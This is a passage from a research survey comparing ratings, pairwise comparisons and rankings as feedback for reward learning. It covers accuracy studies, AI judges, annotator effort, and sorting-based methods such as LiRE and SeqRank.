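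Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared the formats by training agents. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, which included six robot movement tasks, one robot arm task and three driving tasks. Besides ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons and expert demonstrations, the simulated person gave the following:

- **Corrections:** an improved version of something the agent did.
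- **Descriptions:** a value for a group of similar states and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences:** a comparison of two such groups.

For each kind of feedback, they generated 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on them, and then trained an agent on the model's rewards. With error-free feedback, other formats matched or beat comparisons in many environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually did best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. In three environments, agents trained with some formats matched the expert agents. In others, including the swimming task, agents trained with any of the formats fell well short of agents trained on the true reward.

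Each description gave the average true reward of a small group of similar steps, while a rating or comparison covered segments of up to 50 steps. This advantage would be hard to reproduce with people, because a person would have to understand and assign a value to 10,000 such groups.

When Metz and colleagues then added noise, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. The effect on the agents was less consistent, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance. The researchers suggest that the noise had a kind of smoothing effect, making the model rely less on nearly equal pairs. Correlation with the true reward also did not reliably predict how well an agent performed. In a humanoid walking task, agents came close to expert performance with poorly correlated rewards,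 while a four-legged robot did badly with highly correlated ones.

These experiments show how well an algorithm can learn from each format if the feedback has the assumed errors. They can't show which format people use more accurately, because the ratings and comparisons both come from the same true reward. To make comparisons noisy, the simulation perturbs the rewards and then reports which is larger, but the Mechanical Turk results contradict the assumption that people score first and compare afterwards. The simulated rater also keeps the same standard throughout and never tires. The comparison data leave out pairs with nearly equal rewards, which real raters would find hardest. The same limits apply to R4's lead over comparison methods with simulated ratings.

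### When the two formats disagree about language-model answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons from people and from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The answers being judged came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from the same period. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked whether they matched the direct comparisons.

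They conflicted for 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people and for 58% of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of these conflicts were not reversals:

| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| A tie in ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| A tie in comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |

The agreement is still low. If the two formats were unrelated but produced the same shares of wins and ties, they would agree on about 33% of the pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

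Some of the conflict between people's ratings and comparisons is probably ordinary disagreement, because different people gave each. One person's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. When Wang and colleagues had the same people rate two answers and then compare them, the ratings and comparisons agreed closely. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing two answers together and asking for a rating of each. These ratings conflicted with the ratings of single answers for 58% of pairs, so the conflict doesn't arise only from asking for a choice instead of a number. Seeing a second answer may change the judgement, or the judgements may be noisy.

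Ratings and comparisons conflicted more often when the answers had similar ratings. Bansal and colleagues suggest that in these cases people attend to different qualities in each format, but their evidence for this is anecdotal. They say that people rate dense answers higher but prefer accurate ones in comparisons, yet in one of their detailed examples the dense answer won the comparison and got a poor rating.

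The choice of format also affected the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to 553 new prompts, and people judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model improved the win rate over a random Alpaca answer, in percentage points:

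| Human evaluation | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format, but their evidence supports this only for comparisons. The model trained on comparisons had a sizeable lead under comparisons, while the 0.7-point difference under ratings is far too small to be good evidence with 553 prompts. The result does show that two models can differ clearly in one evaluation format and hardly at all in the other.

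### AI judges that score singly or in pairs

AI judges now supply much of the feedback on language models, and the same judge can both rate and compare the same answers. Landesberg (2026) did this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. The judge scored each answer alone from 0 to 100, and separately chose the better answer in each of 7,000 pairs. Landesberg treated a stored reference score for each answer as the truth.

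| | Scoring singly | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The judge used only about 20 of the available scores, so many answers tied. When it directly compared tied answers whose reference scores differed, it nearly always picked a winner, and 78.5% of those picks were correct. The judge could evidently detect differences that its scores did not reflect. The overall gain from comparing is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs matched a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one.

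Comparisons did not do better in every test. When Landesberg had judges compare all four answers to a prompt and accounted for the tokens this used, comparing did worse than scoring, both for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Scoring four answers takes four judgements, while comparing every pair takes six. *SCAN* (2025), a method for evaluating many language models, avoids pairwise judging for this reason, although it describes pairwise judgements as usually more reliable.

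Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a different weakness in comparisons. They had four open-weight models judge pairs of answers, both by comparing the two and by scoring each one. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared answers and in about 9% when they scored them.

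Low flip rates don't prove accuracy, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its verdict. A further test measured accuracy directly by having the judges assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, which a program could check. When an answer that broke the instructions was made more assertive, judges comparing answers identified the better one much less often, while judges scoring them remained about as accurate as before.

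Comparisons also depended on which other answers were present. In a test with two Llama 3 models, changing a third answer reversed the preference between the other two in 7–17% of cases. Tripathi and colleagues found that 8–11% of the preferences they checked for consistency were intransitive, which cannot happen when each answer is scored on its own.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different kinds of pairs. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs of equal quality, so a tie was the correct result. Scoring produced a tie in 85–93% of cases, and comparing did so in 2–7%. In Landesberg's data, only about 16% of pairs had equal reference scores, so most of the judge's ties missed a real difference. Comparing therefore helps when answers differ in substance but adds false preferences when they differ only in style. Some uses also require a grade that doesn't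 depend on other answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for instance, has AI judges use a rubric to give partial credit to single student solutions.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the format. Landesberg had five models score each answer on its own, using 500 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% of the possible gain and Llama-3.3-70B captured 18.6%. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5's scores and its comparisons, though a judge may do well partly because it resembles the source of the reference scores.

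## How much effort does each format ask of people?

A format that gives accurate answers can still be a poor choice if each answer takes too long. Raters spend that time viewing or reading the targets, remembering earlier ones, deciding, and operating the interface. Effort can also affect later answers, so Metz and colleagues treat exhaustion as part of the rater's state when giving feedback.

Suppose a rater is again judging the household robot's attempts to clear a table. To rate one attempt, the rater watches one clip and turns an impression into a number. To compare two attempts, the rater watches two clips but doesn't need a scale. To rank four attempts, the rater watches four clips, makes several decisions, and has to remember the earlier clips or replay them.

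### Why the cost per label misleads

In a study by White and colleagues, 20 people judged clips lasting one to two seconds. Participants gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, which is 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 seconds per comparison. White and colleagues conclude that ratings are easier and more efficient to give.

The result reverses if we count clips instead of answers, since participants judged 17.4 clips a minute by comparing and 14.0 by rating. If each clip lasts 1.5 seconds and people watch the clips in a pair one after the other, a rating took 2.8 seconds beyond the viewing time and a comparison took 3.9. The ratings had only two classes, so an answer in either format carried at most one bit of information.

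The gap also depended on the task. With the running cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to pairs of very similar clips. The gap was smaller for the swimming and hopping robots, whose goals were harder to judge from a single clip.

Experiments that fix the number of labels don't account for these differences. Kharyal and colleagues point out that, for the same number of labels, a person must assess twice as many trajectories when making comparisons as when giving ratings. At the speeds above, 1,000 ratings would take 71 minutes and 1,000 comparisons would take 115. But covering 1,000 clips would take 71 minutes with ratings and 57 with comparisons, since each comparison covers two clips. A fair test would give both formats the same amount of the rater's time, as White and colleagues did.

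Asking a harder question about the same targets can cost little extra time, as with the dollar amounts in Whitfill and Slocum's study.

### How the number of judgements grows

Rating $K$ targets takes $K$ judgements, and comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$. A sorting algorithm needs only about $K \log_2 K$ comparisons, because it infers the remaining pairs by transitivity.

Merge sort, for example, starts by having the rater compare eight trajectories in four pairs. The algorithm then merges the pairs into two sorted lists of four, and those into one list of eight. In each merge, the rater repeatedly compares the best remaining trajectories from the two lists. The first two merges take at most three comparisons each and the last takes at most seven, so the total is at most $4 + 6 + 7 = 17$, against 28 for comparing every pair. No method can guarantee fewer than 16, because 15 yes-or-no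 answers distinguish only 32,768 cases and eight trajectories have 40,320 possible orders.

| Targets | Ratings | All pairs | Merge sort, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 237 |
| 301 | 301 | 45,150 | 2,198 |

The last row matches a real project. In *GitRanking* (2022), eight annotators compared pairs from a set of 301 software topics to decide which was more general. The researchers used an algorithm to pick informative pairs and planned to collect a third of all possible pairs. They expected each comparison to take 25 seconds and estimated a total of 104 hours. At the same speed, a single merge sort would take at most about 15 hours, but it would include no repeated or redundant comparisons to correct mistakes.

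### Sorted pairs take longer to judge

Sorting cuts annotation time by a smaller proportion than it cuts the number of comparisons. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022) had two technicians order 50 brain scans by how much the patient's movement had degraded the image. Each technician judged all 1,225 pairs and, separately, only the pairs that a sorting algorithm selected, which numbered 206 for one technician and 211 for the other.

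Sorting cut the number of comparisons by a factor of almost six, but the expert technician's total time fell only from 25.1 minutes to 10.6, because each comparison took 3.2 seconds instead of 1.2. Jang and colleagues suggest that the technician hurried when facing more than a thousand comparisons. The scans may also have become familiar, since each one appeared 49 times in the full set. The pairs compared during sorting may have been harder too, because a sorting algorithm skips many comparisons whose answers are obvious.

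Choosing pairs to be more informative generally makes them harder for people to compare. The algorithm in *Monte Carlo Sort for unreliable human comparisons* (2016) selects the comparison with the highest expected information, which is the one whose two outcomes are closest to equally likely. People often find these pairs the hardest to tell apart.

The two technicians agreed slightly more when sorting scans than when judging all pairs (a correlation of 0.77 against 0.71), and least when assigning each scan one of four severity grades. With only two people, this is weak evidence that sorting improves quality, but there was no sign that sorting reduced quality.

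### How one mistake spreads through a sorted list

Sorting saves comparisons by never checking an inferred pair, so a single mistake can affect many pairs. Suppose seven trajectories, B to H, are already in the correct order, and the rater must place A, which is better than all of them. A binary search first compares A with E, in the middle of the list. If the rater wrongly prefers E, the algorithm looks for A's place only among F, G and H. A beats G and F, so it ends up in fifth place:

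$$B,\; C,\; D,\; E,\; A,\; F,\; G,\; H.$$

The one mistake has reversed four pairs, three of which the rater never compared. It can also misplace later trajectories that the rater judges correctly. Suppose the next trajectory, X, is worse than A but better than all the others. The search may start with A, which is now near the middle. The rater correctly prefers A to X, so X goes into the lower half, where the rater correctly prefers it to G and F. X ends up sixth instead of second, and eight of the 36 pairs in the list are now wrong.

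If the rater had instead judged every pair among A to H and made the same mistake, A would still have won six of its seven comparisons and tied with B for first place. In a sorted list, the damage also depends on when the mistake happens. Confusing A with B in the last step of the search would reverse only one pair, and people are more likely to confuse trajectories that are close in rank than ones that are far apart.

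As a remedy, *Just Sort It!* (2015) recommends running Quicksort, another sorting algorithm, repeatedly until the budget of comparisons runs out, then discarding the sorted lists and fitting scores to the comparisons themselves. In the example, the reward model would learn from one wrong comparison instead of eight wrong pairs, and further runs would probably place A correctly. However, the implied pairs would no longer enlarge the training set.

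### LiRE: inserting each segment into a list

LiRE, the method of Choi and colleagues, keeps the lists and trains on all the pairs in them. It builds each list as follows:

1. Start with one randomly chosen segment.
2. Draw a new segment and have the rater compare it with one in the middle of the list.
3. If the two are equally good, put the new segment in the same group. Otherwise, continue the search in the better or worse half.
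4. When the segment has a place, draw another. After 100 comparisons, start a new list.

With a budget of 500 comparisons, this gives five lists. Each comparison added about 0.47 new segments on average, so the lists held roughly 240 segments, whereas 500 independent pairs would contain 1,000. But the same 500 answers yielded more than 5,600 training pairs, including ties, or about 11 per comparison.

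Seeing fewer segments could also save viewing time. If the rater remembers a new segment while placing it, each further comparison requires watching only one more segment. The 500 comparisons would then take about 740 viewings instead of 1,000. Choi and colleagues did not measure this, because a simulator answered most of their questions.

The table shows the success rate of the trained robot arm in four tasks, in percent, with 500 simulated comparisons and the same formula for the strengths:

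| Task | Independent pairs | LiRE |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 37 | 67 |
| Close a box | 11 | 52 |
| Turn a dial | 77 | 79 |
| Pull a lever | 70 | 96 |

Longer lists tended to help. When all 500 comparisons went into a single list, success rose to 78% for the button and 99% for the lever. LiRE also lost less performance than independent pairs did when Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the answers at random. This test is harsh because it reverses easy comparisons as often as hard ones, and mistakes about very different segments damage a list most.

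The evidence from people is limited. For the button task, one of the researchers gave 200 comparisons with each method, and the trained arm succeeded 91% of the time with LiRE and 43% with independent pairs. This was a single person who knew the method, and the experiment kept the number of answers equal, not the time spent giving them.

LiRE also limits how raters can share the work. Each question depends on the previous answer, so several raters cannot extend the same list at once. They could build separate lists in parallel, but then no comparison would link segments in different lists.

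### SeqRank: one new trajectory per comparison

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes SeqRank, which compares each new trajectory with one the rater has already seen. The earlier trajectory is the most recent one in the sequential version and the best one so far in the root version. In both versions, $N$ comparisons require $N + 1$ trajectories instead of $2N$, and the algorithm adds the pairs that follow by transitivity.

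The expected number of pairs is easy to work out for the root version. If trajectories arrive in random order, the $i$-th one is the best so far with probability $1/i$. It then beats all $i - 1$ earlier trajectories. Otherwise it loses to the best one, which gives a single pair. The expected number of new pairs is therefore

$$\frac{1}{i}(i-1) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{i}\Big) = \frac{2(i-1)}{i},$$

which approaches two per comparison. The sequential version approaches 1.39. For eight trajectories, seven comparisons give an average of 10.6 pairs in the root version and 9.3 in the sequential one, out of 28. The result is a partial order, since most trajectories that lose to the best one remain unrelated to each other.

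Hwang and colleagues tested both versions with simulated answers. In five movement tasks, with budgets of 200 to 40,000 comparisons, the root version's average reward was 29% higher than that of independent pairs, and the sequential version's was 10% higher. Nearly two thirds of the root version's gain came from the task with a walking four-legged robot, where results varied greatly between runs. In six robot arm tasks, with 1,000 to 20,000 comparisons, the average success rates were 82% for the root version, 67% for the sequential version and 66% for independent pairs.

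Choi and colleagues compared SeqRank with LiRE on eight arm tasks, using the same formula for the strengths in both. With 500 comparisons, LiRE averaged 75% and SeqRank 62%. With 1,000, LiRE averaged 83% and SeqRank 67%. SeqRank's lists had two or three levels on average, while LiRE's had about nine.

SeqRank may be more pleasant to use, however. In one study, 35 people rated each method from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more satisfaction and less stress. Independent pairs averaged 2.20, the sequential version 3.00 and the root version 3.93. Participants said it was convenient to compare each new trajectory with their favourite. This fits the idea that memory is part of the effort, because the rater already knows one of the two clips. But most participants gave only 20 comparisons per method, and satisfaction and stress shared a single score, so we can't tell which of them changed.

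### How demanding people find ratings and comparisons

White and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire after each half-hour session. People found comparisons more demanding and more difficult than ratings, and felt more insecure and discouraged while giving them. They also thought they had done the task better with ratings. Yet they liked the two formats equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

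These answers concern the simplest ratings, and a finer scale may take more effort. When one of the researchers rated clips of the cheetah on scales of two to eight classes, the agent learned better with three to seven classes than with eight. White and colleagues think that the classes become harder to tell apart as their number grows. The test used one expert and three training runs per scale.

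Kharyal and colleagues measured workload in their study of R4, in which all eight participants used at least four classes. Overall workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, averaged 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Mental demand and effort both averaged 2.29, and the feeling of being hurried averaged 1.71. The average for each question is a whole number of sevenths, so the averages probably include only seven people's answers.

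The low overall figure doesn't show that ratings are easier than comparisons, because nobody in the R4 study gave comparisons. Comparisons can score just as low. In *CRED* (2026), people compared robot trajectories that the system selected in one of three ways, and the median workload on the same questionnaire was 1.83, 2.33 or 2.67, depending on the method. These numbers are not directly comparable with R4's because the tasks and people differed. Still, the choice of pairs evidently affects how hard comparing feels.

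### Judging several targets at once

Asking about more items at once yields more judgements for the time spent viewing them, but it demands more attention. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface where a person selects two groups of similar clips and says which group is better. If the groups contain $m$ and $n$ clips, the software draws $\max(m, n)$ pairs from them as training data. The researchers first tried using all $m \times n$ pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

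Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences, with an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for the pairwise one. But the preference count includes every pair drawn from the groups, so people didn't necessarily make 86.7% more judgements. One wrong judgement about two groups also produces several wrong pairs at once. Robots trained with the group interface earned 61% more reward on average, but the difference was not statistically significant with ten people.

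Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. One of the most successful participants said it allowed more comparisons at once but was "more cognitively demanding". Part of the benefit may come from letting people choose which clips to compare. In a simulation with equal numbers of preferences, group comparisons did worse than ordinary pairs when an algorithm selected the groups, but slightly better when a simulated person selected them by exploring the clips.

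*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) found a clearer loss of accuracy in a different task, matching photographs of celebrities. When online workers saw one pair at a time, the average worker found 78% of the true matches. When they had to find all the matches between two columns of three photographs, this fell to 53%. The larger question cut the cost by a factor of nine, and combining ten workers' answers using a method that corrects for careless workers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Large ranking questions could have a similar effect, although ranking differs from matching.

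The same experiments showed little sign that fatigue reduced accuracy. Workers who did more matching tasks were slightly more accurate, and the number of tasks explained less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. But workers could stop whenever they liked, so those who grew tired may have left before their accuracy fell. The result is therefore weak evidence about raters who must finish a long session.

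### What one hour of rating time provides

Longer rankings take people more work, and theory has not always shown that the extra work is worthwhile. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) reports that the guarantees in several earlier papers do not improve, and can even get worse, as rankings get longer.

We estimate the effort for two kinds of target, short clips and long written answers. White and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds to view a clip, 2.8 to rate it and 3.9 to decide between two. For the answers, we assume 60 seconds to read one and 10 seconds for each rating or comparison. None of the studies above timed rankings of different lengths, so we assume that ranking four targets takes five comparisons, the most that merge sort needs. Ranking four clips then takes $4 \times 1.5 + 5 \times 3.9 = 25.5$ seconds if the rater remembers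 every clip, or $5 \times 6.9 = 34.5$ seconds if the rater views both clips at every comparison.

| Format | Clips: judgements per hour | Clips: bits, at most | Answers: judgements per hour | Answers: bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, two classes | 837 | 837 | 51 | 51 |
| Ratings, five classes | 837 | 1,944 | 51 | 119 |
| Separate pairs | 522 | 522 | 28 | 28 |
| Rankings of four, remembered | 141 | 647 | 12 | 57 |
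| Rankings of four, viewed again | 104 | 478 | 5.5 | 25 |

For clips, the 141 rankings imply 847 pairs, 62% more than the number of separate comparisons, but provide only 24% more information. For long answers, reading takes most of the time, so a ranking made from memory provides about twice as much information per hour as separate pairs. This advantage disappears if the rater has to reread the answers for each comparison.

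Five-class ratings have the highest limit in both cases, but the table is based on the assumptions that they take no longer than two-class ratings and that raters use all five classes equally often. It also does not account for errors. If a rater gives nearly every answer four stars, the ratings may provide less information than the comparisons, and differences in strictness between raters reduce that information further.

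How the formats compare in effort depends on how often people look back at earlier clips or answers. A pilot study can measure this by logging every replayed clip, every return to an earlier answer, and the total time. If raters keep rereading when they rank four answers, shorter lists or separate pairs will make better use of their time.
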